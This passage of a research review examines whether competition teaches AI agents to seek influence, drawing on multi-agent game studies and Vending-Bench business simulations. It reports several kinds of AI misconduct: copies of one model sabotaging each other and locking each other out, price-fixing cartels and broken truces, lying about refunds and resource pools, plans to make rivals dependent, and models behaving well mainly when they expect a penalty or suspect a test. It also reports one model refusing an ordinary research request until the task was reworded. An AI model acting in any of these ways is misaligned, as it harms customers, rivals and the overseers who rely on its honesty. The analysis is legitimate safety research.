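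The agent that blocked the trade had influence because it could control whether two others exchanged food. But the agent with greens protected itself by bribing the blocker, not by gaining control over it. That agent had no way to exclude a rival, and it might have learned to do so in a world with a beam or a lockable door. How often controlling behaviour appears in experiments therefore depends heavily on which tools the designers provide. Researchers also tend to build games in which conflict can occur, so counting the published games with conflict would be a poor way to estimate how common it is by default.

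### What an agent loses by defeat

In the contest models, a longer horizon produced more Hawks when control lasted but defeat was only a temporary setback. The games differ widely in both respects:

| Game | What a defeated agent loses | How long the winner benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Apples, for a set time | For the same time |
| Commons game | Apples, for 25 steps | For 25 steps, or longer if it can hold a region |
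| Territory | All its claims and the rest of the episode | For the rest of the episode |
| Hide-and-seek | Points while the other team is winning | For as long as the objects stay locked |
| Chicken Coop | 10 points each if both fight | For one round |

An agent removed for 25 steps loses about 93% of its discounted future at γ = 0.9 but only 22% at γ = 0.99. A region that an agent can hold for the rest of the episode also becomes more valuable as γ rises. The commons game with defensible rooms therefore comes closest to a case where a longer horizon turns every agent into a Hawk. A longer horizon also favours Hawks in Gathering, but for a different reason. The prize there is temporary, like the removal, so the horizon matters mainly because an agent must aim before it benefits.

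Agents in Gathering fire more when removal lasts longer, but this doesn't show that they ignore the danger of defeat, because a longer removal means more apples for the winner as well as fewer for the loser. An experimenter could separate the two effects by keeping the removal time fixed and taking points from any agent that is hit. If the contest models apply, agents should fire less as this penalty grows, but only if holding fire makes them less likely to be hit. In a game where agents that hold fire are hit just as often, a larger penalty could make shooting first more worthwhile.

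Chicken Coop fits the models better, because agents can avoid a fight by yielding. Two Hawks lose 10 points each, more than the 7-point gap between winning and yielding, and the agents settled into conventions instead of fighting constantly. Territory should also encourage caution, because defeat is final. But without firing rates, the scores can't show whether the successful groups held back or fought less destructively.

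### An experiment on persistence

None of these experiments measured whether agents hold on to influence after it stops paying. Nor did any of them train matched agents without rivals and then offer both groups the same opportunity to gain control. The comparison proposed earlier, between agents trained with rivals, with teammates and alone, could supply both tests if the gap in the wall had a door that an agent could shut. It also needs a fourth group, which faces floods instead of raiders. Every agent would earn 1 point for each piece of food:

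| Group | Company during training | What the door does |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Others that sometimes raid its food | Keeps raiders out |
| Team | Others that share its reward | Separates teammates |
| Flood | None, but floods destroy food as often as raids do | Keeps floods out |
| Alone | None, and its food is safe | Nothing useful |

The flood group matters because agents might learn to shut doors against any repeated loss, whether or not another agent causes it. After training, the experimenters would stop the learning and put each agent alone on a new map with plenty of food. Shutting the door there would gain the agent nothing and would take time in which it could have collected 0, 1, 5 or 20 pieces of food. The experimenters would measure the most food each agent gives up to shut the door.

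If the rivals group gave up more than the flood group, its agents would have learned something lasting from competition that agents don't learn from ordinary losses. If the two groups gave up the same amount, the agents would have learned a general habit of protection. A further test could replace the door with an unfamiliar device, such as a lever that cuts off a visitor's food. Agents that gave up food to use the lever on a harmless visitor would be seeking influence much more generally.

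Half of the rivals group should also spend some training episodes visibly alone. Otherwise, an agent's caution might reflect a gap in its training rather than a strong tendency to seek control.

The experiment would need many independent runs, because chance can decide which agent dominates. Baker and colleagues based their main hide-and-seek results on three runs. If a behaviour appears in a fifth of runs, there is about a 1 in 2 chance that it appears in none of three runs, but only about a 1 in 800 chance that it appears in none of 30. The experimenters should report each agent's result separately, since an average could hide a few agents that give up a great deal for control when most give up nothing. They could then restart training without rivals and count how many episodes pass before each agent stops shutting the door.

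## Language-model agents placed in competition

The agents in the games above began as untrained networks, so they learned all their behaviour toward rivals from the games. A language model already has habits when it enters a contest, because developers have trained it to predict enormous quantities of text, most of it written by people, and then to follow instructions. In the studies below, researchers put finished models into contests but didn't train them there. An agent that attacks a rival may be doing what people in stories do when food runs out, or responding to incentives described in its prompt. Neither would show that competition taught it to attack. These studies therefore provide evidence about the usefulness claim and the dispositions of particular models, but hardly any about the learning claim. Many of them also used models from 2024 and 2025, which are much less capable than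 the best models of late 2026.

### Three agents and one codebase

In Anthropic's experiment with incompatible instructions, three copies of one Claude model were each told to translate the same program into a different programming language. At first, none of them knew the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model and observed each episode for four hours. With every model tested, the copies soon concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own. They cut off one another's access, stopped one another's programs and disguised their own interference.

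Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, in passivity if all but one refused to continue, and in a truce if all the agents agreed to stand down or accepted some other settlement, while the rest never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, whereas most episodes with the older Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

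Greater ability doesn't fully explain the contrast. Anthropic notes that its most capable models often locked the others out before settling the conflict productively, and that skilled agents can take forceful steps sooner. It suspects that the difference lies partly in whether a model considers what the other agents are trying to do. Copies that first saw hostility but then recognised a clash of instructions often apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in. The models' training differs in many ways, so the experiment can't show which difference made the later model more likely to seek a truce.

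An agent that locks the others out gains influence because it then decides whose version of the program runs. The copies sought this influence partly for protection, since they believed the others were attacking them. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, an agent that had already won by force reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. This is evidence against a fixed drive to hold on to control, at least over a few hours and in these models.

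In the contest models, an agent that locks out its rivals plays Hawk and one that gives up plays Dove. A truce can work like a convention. In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to test which language ran the program fastest and let the winner keep the codebase, much as stags settle some disputes by roaring. The agent assigned Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win, and it warned itself in its reasoning not to be caught choosing a convenient measure. The losers then abandoned their users' instructions. Anthropic classifies this as a truce, although one agent achieved its whole aim by influencing the rules.

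The comparison with Hawk and Dove fails in two places. First, an agent that loses this fight can't finish its task but suffers no injury. Hawk and Dove predicts that everyone will fight when injury does less harm than the prize is worth, yet episodes with Mythos 5 almost always ended in a truce. Agents running on any of the models could also refer the dispute to people, which no animal can do, and they did so in many of the episodes that ended well. Second, each model met only copies of itself. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether seeking a truce is evolutionarily stable, because it doesn't show how two copies of Mythos 5 would fare against a copy of Opus 4.6 that kept escalating.

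Role-play seems a weaker explanation here than in the simulations below, because Anthropic modelled the scenario on behaviour it had seen in real use and the agents worked with ordinary programming tools. One copy of Mythos Preview considered locking the others out but worried about harming "real colleagues", which suggests it hadn't dismissed the situation as a test. This is a single excerpt of reasoning, and other copies may have taken a different view.

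### Rivals that cooperate against someone else

Anthropic also put between three and eight agents in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. All paid the same wholesale price of 10. Buyers in such a game choose the cheapest seller, so rivals should undercut one another until hardly any profit remains. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

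A short calculation shows why peace can pay. If $n$ sellers charge the same price and share the sales, each earns $1/n$ of the total profit in every round. A seller that undercuts the rest slightly takes nearly all the profit once, but earns nothing afterwards if the others start a price war. Sharing is better if

$$\frac{1}{n(1-\gamma)}>1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \gamma>1-\frac1n$$

With three sellers, γ must exceed about 0.67, and with eight it must exceed 0.875. A longer horizon therefore reduces conflict between the sellers, but buyers pay higher prices. The agents gain influence as a group over people who aren't players in the game.

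Collusion was less consistent in a similar experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Three sellers set prices for ten rounds and could message one another. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices kept rising or stayed high. This happened in one of five runs with a basic prompt, none of five when the prompt also advised valuing long-term returns, and three of five when it added a patient, reward-seeking persona. The persona may have caused the increase, but with so few runs the differences could easily be due to chance.

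Similarity between copies is another possible cause. Anthropic found that agents running on the same model often make the same choice without any strategic reason. In one software project, 18 of 30 agents gave a new code branch the same name. Copies that think alike will tend to set similar prices, but they won't necessarily cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all chose the same strategy and then betrayed one another at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

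Huang and colleagues also saw two rivals form an alliance against a third. Agents A, B and C queued in that order for a single processor. Each had a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage, and there were only 20 cheap hours, enough for two complete jobs. An agent that had just finished a stage could promote another agent to the front of the queue if it moved to the back itself. In four of six trials, A promoted C after finishing its first stage. It never promoted B, which was already next. C usually promoted A in return, and when promotions were free, A and C tended to take turns until they had used all the cheap hours and B couldn't finish.

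The rules explain much of this. If all three agents had waited their turn, their first stages would have used 18 of the 20 cheap hours. The remaining two hours would have been too few for anyone's second stage, and no agent could have afforded to run it at the higher price, so none would have finished. The alliance allowed two agents to finish.

One of A's stated reasons is harder to explain in this way. In some trials, A worked out that promoting C would earn it the same profit as doing nothing, and chose to promote C because this "introduces instability for my competitors at no cost to me". That comes closer to seeking influence that earns no reward, but A gave up nothing to get it. When each promotion cost $80, the alliance lasted only until A had completed its own job, since paying to help C finish would have brought A no further benefit.

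### Scarcity and survival

In the apple games, shortages led trained agents to attack. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested language models under a more extreme shortage. Their simulation resembles Sugarscape, a classic model of simple agents that gather food on a grid. Every action uses energy, and an agent that runs out dies. In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food on the map. Either could share energy with the other, or kill it and take its energy.

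| Model | Attacked, standard prompt | Attacked, prompt calls it a game | Shared, standard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Five of the eight language models never attacked, and in many trials the two agents searched for food together until both died. The contest models, by contrast, predict attacks here because the attacker kills its target outright, the only danger is that the target strikes first, and neither agent has much future to lose.

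The second column shows the results after adding one sentence to the prompt, telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct, because it mostly disappeared when the model was told it was playing a game. The change could equally mean that the model was completing a different kind of story. The standard prompt included killing others for their energy among the available actions, a warning about death and a request for the agent's "thoughts and feelings". Softer wording for the attack produced similar behaviour, so the word "kill" alone wasn't responsible. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model. With so few trials, a difference as large as GPT-4o's would arise about 8% of the time even if the added sentence had no effect.

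In a further test without rivals, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure, either along a safe path or through a poisoned area that the prompt described as deadly. GPT-4o obeyed every time when the path was safe but only a third of the time when it was poisoned. A single survival instinct would not explain the results of both tests, because the models that attacked were not the ones that avoided the poison. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials but always crossed the poison, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually refused to cross. GPT-4o's caution also shows that a model can protect itself instead of completing its task even when no competitor is present.

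*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) varied scarcity in steps. Its Survival Arena is a 9-by-9 grid where 16 agents, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gather food, trade, move and fight. Each agent uses up a fixed amount of food every turn, called upkeep, and dies when it has none left. The attack rates per turn in the table are calculated from Pasichnyk's totals.

| Upkeep | Turns played | Attacks | Attacks per turn | Trades | Survivors |
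|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, first run | 60 | 76 | 1.27 | 11 | 3 |
| 2, second run | 60 | 85 | 1.42 | 12 | 4 |
| 4 | 60 | 63 | 1.05 | 12 | 2 |
| 5 | 60 | 61 | 1.02 | 29 | 2 |
| 6 | 58 | 39 | 0.67 | 16 | 1 |
| 7 | 20 | 19 | 0.95 | 8 | 1 |

The number of attacks fell as upkeep rose, mainly because agents died before they could fight. Attacks made up about 12% of all actions at the lowest upkeep and 9% at the highest, so scarcity did not make the surviving agents more aggressive. Trade peaked at 29 trades at a medium level of upkeep. Pasichnyk compares this to the Yerkes-Dodson law in psychology, which holds that moderate stress produces the best performance. However, every level except the lowest had only one run, so the peak could be due to chance.

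In another version, the agents competed to reproduce and food was easy to get. They made no attacks. Pasichnyk attributes this to the change in pressure, but this version also had a smaller map, fewer turns and new actions, including sending messages, and any of these differences might have contributed. This version, too, was run only once.

Sabotage was rare in the simulation that Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Energy Society*. Five agents, running on small open models, spent energy on every word they generated and earned it by answering exam questions. The researchers told them to maximise either their own energy or the group's total. When the researchers halved the number of questions, agents with the competitive goal chose the same question more often, which meant splitting the reward if both got it right, but the three smallest models still survived all 30 rounds.

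Hansen and colleagues let agents spend 10 units of energy to cancel a question. Only one agent did so, four times in total, and only under the competitive goal. This is weaker evidence of peacefulness than it looks, because even a completely selfish agent had little reason to cancel a question. An agent that did so gave up its chance to answer one that round, and its rivals' losses added nothing to its own energy. A better test would reward agents for finishing ahead of the others, or let an agent that cancels a question keep the energy its rivals lose.

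The wording of the goal had a large effect on generosity. In the main experiment, agents never donated energy under the competitive goal, but one agent spent 29% of its actions on donations under the cooperative goal, mostly to revive larger models that had run out. The competitive agents also used advice to their own advantage, more often recommending the same question to several others while planning to answer a different one themselves. This is a mild way to influence rivals, and it takes little extra effort when the agents are already exchanging recommendations.

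Shared computing power produced more consistent trouble. Huang and colleagues had five agents request between 2 and 8 units each from a server with 20. If the requests added up to more than 20, the server cut every agent's share according to

$$\text{received}=\text{requested}\times\left(\frac{20}{\text{total requested}}\right)^2$$

If all five agents ask for 4 units, each gets 4. If one asks for 8 instead, it gets about 5.6 and the others get 2.8 each. If all five ask for 8, each gets only 2. Under this rule, an agent gets more by asking for the maximum, whatever the others do, so the agents face a prisoner's dilemma like the one in Gathering.

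Agents requested the most when their prompt put their own task ahead of the server's limit. They requested less when it put the limit first or gave neither priority, but excessive requests occurred under all three prompts. The incentive is enough to explain this without a general drive for resources. Anthropic saw a more extreme case when agents shared a job queue and had no other way to coordinate. In one run, they submitted 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

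### What agents do with power they already have

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one agent power from the start. Four agents share a pool worth $120. In each of 12 rounds they take money from it, and whatever remains doubles, up to $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses for good. In the basic game, all four agents have the same rights and may take up to $30 each. In another version, one agent is a king, who sees what the other three have taken and may then take any amount of the rest.

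Across eleven models, adding a king reduced the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds by 72.7%. A boss, who also moved last but had the same $30 limit as everyone else, reduced it by 34.5%. Results varied widely between models, as these six show. The last column compares the king's first move with the average for 19 people who played king in an earlier laboratory experiment.

| King | Average share taken of what the others left | Runs lasting 12 rounds | Taken in round one |
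|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.7% | 5 of 5 | $17.40 |
| o3 | 41.9% | 2 of 5 | $12.60 |
| GPT-5 | 37.5% | 0 of 5 | $25.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.0% | 0 of 5 | $60.00 |
| o4-mini | 90.0% | 0 of 5 | $28.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 0 of 5 | $72.60 |
| People | – | – | $18.16 |

The people played only one round, so they had no future pool to protect. The models did have one, but most of the kings they played still took more than the people had. This was usually a mistake even by selfish standards. Each agent earns a third of a point for every dollar it takes and a quarter of a point for every dollar left in the pool. If nobody takes anything, each earns 30 points a round, or 360 over the game. A king that takes all of an untouched pool earns 40 points and ends the game. Taking everything is the better choice only in the last round, and in the runs that Borah plots, the kings played by GPT-4o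 and o3 took little until then.

Ignorance doesn't fully explain the mistakes. GPT-4o mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions on a separate test, but as king it emptied the pool almost immediately. The title "king" might have encouraged it to act like a fictional tyrant, so Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral letters for two models. GPT-4o mini still took 98.3% of what remained, and GPT-4o still kept the pool from running out in all five runs. Changing the names made little difference, although the prompt still described one agent's special powers.

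In another version, the king announced the size of the pool to the others, who couldn't check it. Across six models, kings gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Most of the models understated it, which would lead the others to take less and leave more for the king. An agent that uses false information to control what others do exercises influence, though here the rules of the game gave it the opportunity. None of these versions shows whether an agent would give anything up to become king.

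### Which strategies spread

Evolutionary tournaments test whether aggression lasts once successful strategies become more common. They mostly use the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players who cooperate earn 3 points each, and two who defect earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, had language models choose every move in matches against ten well-known strategies, including Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. After each of five phases, higher-scoring strategies gained more copies. The researchers varied the expected length of matches by changing the chance that a match would end after each round.

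Against an opponent that never forgives, a single defection gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round. Ignoring the limit of 30 rounds, the expected later loss is 18 points when the match has a 10% chance of ending after each round, 6 points when the chance is 25%, and 0.67 points when it is 75%. Of these three cases, defecting first raises a player's expected score only in the last. A longer horizon made trained agents more aggressive in Gathering, but here it gives players more reason to cooperate, because the same opponent can still retaliate.

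In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and punished those that defected. OpenAI's models kept cooperating and did very badly in hostile populations. In one tournament, Gemini displaced all but one of its rivals, including the OpenAI agent. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving, yet it did better than OpenAI's model when the two met. The models handled competition differently, but the prompt told all of them to maximise their own score, so Gemini's ruthlessness partly reflected its instructions. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once.

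The models' explanations often mentioned how long a match was likely to last, though not always correctly. In a match with a 25% chance of ending each round, Gemini's stated reason for defecting was that the game might stop soon. Its opponent was playing a generous version of Tit for Tat, which would have resumed cooperating if Gemini had cooperated.

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies, with instructions to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. They then simulated populations of 12 players. At each step, one player was copied, with higher scorers more likely to be chosen, and the copy replaced a random player. This continued until only one attitude remained. In the noisy matches, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. The table gives the percentage of 100 simulations that ended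 with everyone aggressive.

| Model and prompt | One third aggressive at start | Same, with noise | Two thirds aggressive at start | Same, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, basic | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| ChatGPT-4o, revises its strategy | 19 | 28 | 49 | 63 |
| ChatGPT-4o, real-world scenario | 13 | 23 | 35 | 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, basic | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, revises its strategy | 16 | 37 | 50 | 60 |
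| If attitude made no difference | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

Aggression did better than chance in only one of these 20 cases, by a margin that could easily be random. Cooperative and neutral strategies, which behaved almost identically, usually spread. Noise helped aggression in nine of the ten comparisons. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise helps because an opponent can't tell a deliberate defection from an accident, so it has less reason to retaliate.

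The starting mix matters because ChatGPT-4o's basic strategies have two stable outcomes, like the game with Retaliators and Bullies. Two aggressive players average 1.81 points a round against each other, while a cooperative player gets 1.55 against an aggressive one. Two cooperative players average 3.00, while an aggressive player gets 2.09 against a cooperative one. If a share $a$ of a large population is aggressive, aggression pays better when

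$$1.81a+2.09(1-a)>1.55a+3.00(1-a)$$

which requires $a$ to exceed about 78%. Below that level, selection favours cooperation, and above it a few peaceful players can't recover. When ChatGPT-4o criticised and revised its own strategies, its aggressive ones scored better, largely because they cooperated more.

Later studies partly agree. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) extended the method to newer models and found that cooperation still had the advantage in populations of 12. It notes that this appears to conflict with research on hundreds of agents, in which newer models made outcomes worse for the whole society. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applied replicator dynamics to agents whose programs could read one another. In a contest over coins, agents told only to maximise their payoff displaced both those told to cooperate and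 those told to deceive.

Prompts affect all these tournaments, because the researchers chose which attitudes competed. The models may also have recognised a famous game from their training text. Willis and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing situations such as trade negotiations, but both models still wrote strategies that plainly came from game theory. In one of these situations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently refused to write an aggressive strategy for academic scientists deciding whether to share their findings, so the researchers changed the scientists to commercial engineers, and the refusals stopped.

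## Language models whose training included competition

Contests between finished models give little evidence about whether competition during training teaches models to seek power by default. A direct test would be to train two versions of a model, only one of them against opponents, and then put both among rivals. Two Claude models from spring 2026 come fairly close to such a pair, because Anthropic dropped some training against hostile agents from the later one and explained why.

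### Rival vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on long tasks, runs a simulated business called Vending-Bench. In the current version, described in *Vending-Bench 2*, a language model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds wholesalers, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some wholesalers overcharge or try to cheat it. Deliveries can arrive late, and suppliers can go out of business. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

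Vending-Bench Arena puts several of these businesses at the same location. The agents can email one another, trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). All the agents lose profit in a price war, and all can gain by keeping prices high together, so the game isn't constant-sum. An agent profits from a rival's trouble only if customers move to its own machine.

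The prompt tells each agent to maximise its profits and that its performance depends "solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. The Opus 4.7 prompt also tells the agent to do "whatever it takes". A run ends early if the agent fails to pay a $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. The starting money would cover that fee for 250 days even if the agent sold nothing, so an agent that merely falls behind its rivals is in little danger of shutdown.

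Agents in the Arena are prompted to make money, so one that takes control of a rival's supplies may be using influence for that purpose. This would be evidence about how a model pursues an assigned goal among rivals, but hardly any evidence that it would pursue influence without such a goal.

### Deception and influence are different

Andon Labs had found what it calls deceptive and power-seeking conduct in three earlier Claude models, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Its examples include forming price cartels, lying about having paid refunds, and controlling a competitor's supplies to dictate its prices. Only some of this is influence in the sense used here. A cartel gives its members joint influence over what customers pay, even if they are honest with each other, whereas an agent that lies about a refund keeps a few dollars but gains no influence over anyone.

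Control over a rival's supplies is the clearest case of influence. In an invented example, a rival sells 20 cans a day at a profit of 80 cents each and buys them all from one competitor. If that competitor stops delivering and the rival needs five days to find another supplier, it loses $80. It should accept any demand that costs it less than that, such as raising its prices for a weekend. If it keeps a second supplier that can deliver the next day, it loses only $16. Li and Dennis would measure the competitor's power similarly, by how much harm it could choose to do.

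Some tactics combine deception with influence. Futurism describes a Claude model that sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. It also sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors that were desperate for stock. Raising its rivals' costs made it harder for them to undercut the agent, much as the hiders in hide-and-seek locked away the seekers' ramps to protect themselves. But the agent also had an immediate reason to raise those costs, because it sold more when its rivals had to charge more.

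### What changed between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8

Andon Labs tested Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and found none of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour it had seen in the earlier models except price-fixing, which was less frequent. The new model was also much worse at business. It sent fraudulent wholesalers roughly thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 had, and accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. In the Arena, it lost to both Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

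Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, which covers the model's abilities and safety, states that Opus 4.7 was trained in "business skills and robustness against adversarial agents". Anthropic found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", so it left the training out of Opus 4.8. It attributes Opus 4.8's weaker results to the model being more susceptible to scammers and less able to negotiate with other agents.

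This is the best available evidence that teaching a language model to withstand hostile agents can also change how it treats others. The developer knew what it had removed, and misconduct and resistance to scams declined together. The guarding model described earlier would predict something similar if influence were a form of protection, because an agent that no longer prepared for hostile opponents would stop trying to control them and would be harmed more when they attacked.

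But the details fit that explanation poorly. The scams came from suppliers, whereas the worst attempts at control targeted competing vending businesses. Dictating a competitor's prices does not stop a fraudulent wholesaler from keeping a deposit. The obvious protections are to check a supplier's reputation, place a small first order and keep an alternative ready, none of which requires power over a rival. If training against adversarial agents produced both caution towards suppliers and dominance over competitors, it may have taught the model to treat every counterparty as an opponent. The dominance would then be an accidental side effect of training, like the traits Soubki and colleagues describe, rather than a sign that the model had learned to use influence to protect itself.

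"Adversarial agents" could also mean several things, including commercial rivals, dishonest sellers and attackers who hide instructions in a web page. An agent can learn to ignore hidden instructions without influencing the attacker, but practising against rivals may teach it that it does better when those rivals depend on it. The exercises would be more direct evidence about competition if they had included rivals that the agent could control.

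Anthropic removed two kinds of training at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Business training alone could have taught the model to lie in negotiations and squeeze competitors, because both can raise profits even when nobody is hostile. Robustness training against adversaries alone could also have taught the model this behaviour, or it could have taken both kinds of training. To separate the effects, Anthropic would need two more versions of the model, one with only the business training and one with only the robustness training. If the robustness-only version tried to control its rivals and the business-only version didn't, that would considerably strengthen the protection argument.

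Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 also improved on most of its alignment measures, taking fewer reckless actions and being more honest about flawed code. Whatever caused these broader changes could explain some of the improvement in the Arena.

Opus 4.8 may have behaved well partly because it performed poorly. At its highest effort setting, it used about five times as many tokens for reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it reached its memory limit sooner and condensed its records more than twice as often. It also rewrote one strategy document about 100 times per run. Making a rival dependent takes planning over many simulated days, and an agent that keeps losing track of its plans may never manage it. Opus 4.8 earned much more at a lower effort setting, but still less than Opus 4.7, so memory explains some of its difficulties but not all.

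A single run may account for much of the thirtyfold difference in scam losses, although Opus 4.8 was clearly easier to cheat. In that run, it sent more than $9,000 to a supplier selling an expensive "membership". Andon Labs usually averages five runs for each model, and this loss would add about $1,800 to a five-run average.

Opus 4.8 still sought some influence. It joined price cartels and frequently threatened other agents with price wars if they undercut the agreed price. In one message it warned that a competitor "would bleed out first in a race to the bottom". By the definition used here, this is an attempt to influence a rival, though Andon Labs doesn't count it as power-seeking.

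Opus 4.8's reasons for restraint were not very reassuring. When it refused to collude, it tended to mention possible punishment, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had more often mentioned ethics. Opus 4.8 also often recognised that it was in a simulation, and sometimes considered what penalties the designers might have included. If it held back because it expected a penalty, it might behave worse where it expected none.

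Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had behaved in similar ways, which weakens the link between Opus 4.7's training and its misconduct. Anthropic gives Opus 4.7 only as an example of the effects of training environments, so the other two models may have had similar training, or the misconduct may arise without it. Anthropic also writes that the training "contributed" to the problem, so there may be other causes.

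Tests outside business give a little evidence on whether the learned behaviour persists there. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether models working as research agents would sabotage AI safety research. Opus 4.8 behaved much like Opus 4.7 overall. When the institute started the models partway through an act of sabotage, Opus 4.8 continued it in 1% of cases and Opus 4.7 in none. If training against adversaries had given Opus 4.7 a general drive to undermine others, we might expect it to have sabotaged the research more often. But sabotaging research isn't the same as seeking influence, and both models could often tell these tests apart from real use.

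### Later models

The improvement didn't continue in Claude Fable 5, the next Claude model that Andon Labs tested. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how the model planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In its reasoning, Fable 5 wrote about "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". It also mentioned an opportunity to profit, so the plan doesn't show that it would have given anything up for control.

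In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed cartels. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 finished behind both. It may have proposed cartels partly because it communicated more, sending other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did. But even after adjusting for this, its rate of messages about coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's.

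Andon Labs also ran internal business simulations, separate from the Arena. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large in either direction would still arise about 10% of the time. Together with the five Arena games, the result makes a real difference between the models likely, but it is weak evidence about the cause. Andon Labs published its tests of the two models only twelve days apart, so Fable 5 was probably a parallel project and not a revision of Opus 4.8.

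Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to induce it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids conduct that others could easily detect, regardless of how much harm it would do. If so, the model would use influence only where it expects not to be caught.

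Opus 5 returned to collusion in July. It proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also broke 11 truces, compared with two for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

One of GPT-5.6 Sol's broken agreements, described in Сизов (2026), *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (in Ukrainian), shows why these truces fail. All the agents were paying $1.50 a bottle for water, and Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15. Sol then cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the new price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty or disqualification.

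If three agents share the sales equally at $2.15, each earns about 22 cents for every bottle sold at the location. An agent that undercuts the others by one cent earns 64 cents on every bottle until they respond. The threat of a price war could deter this, as in Anthropic's pricing game. But Opus 5 only matched the lower price, which left Sol with almost the same profit per bottle as before. Even if the others had matched it after a single day, Sol's extra profit from that day would have made up for the profit lost over about four months at the lower price.

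Sol's complaint was another attempt to gain influence, because disqualification would have removed a competitor, as a successful hit does in the apple game. It failed because everyone who wrote to the management address got the same automatic reply, and nobody intervened. In a company whose managers did act on such reports, an agent could learn that complaining is an effective way to harm its rivals.

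Breaking a truce is also a poor way to build lasting influence. Opus 5 could gain a few days of extra sales by deceiving its partners, but the deception gave them a reason to distrust its next offer. Customers benefited because each broken agreement brought back some price competition. The broken truces are therefore better evidence of deception than of a drive for control.

Other models did well with less misconduct. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicised a result in which GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena while using clean tactics. Altman has an obvious interest in the comparison, but Andon Labs agrees that GPT-5.5 quoted accurate prices to suppliers. Opus 4.7 did better in solo runs, where it averaged $10,937 to GPT-5.5's $7,524, but its tactics didn't bring it victory against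 rivals.

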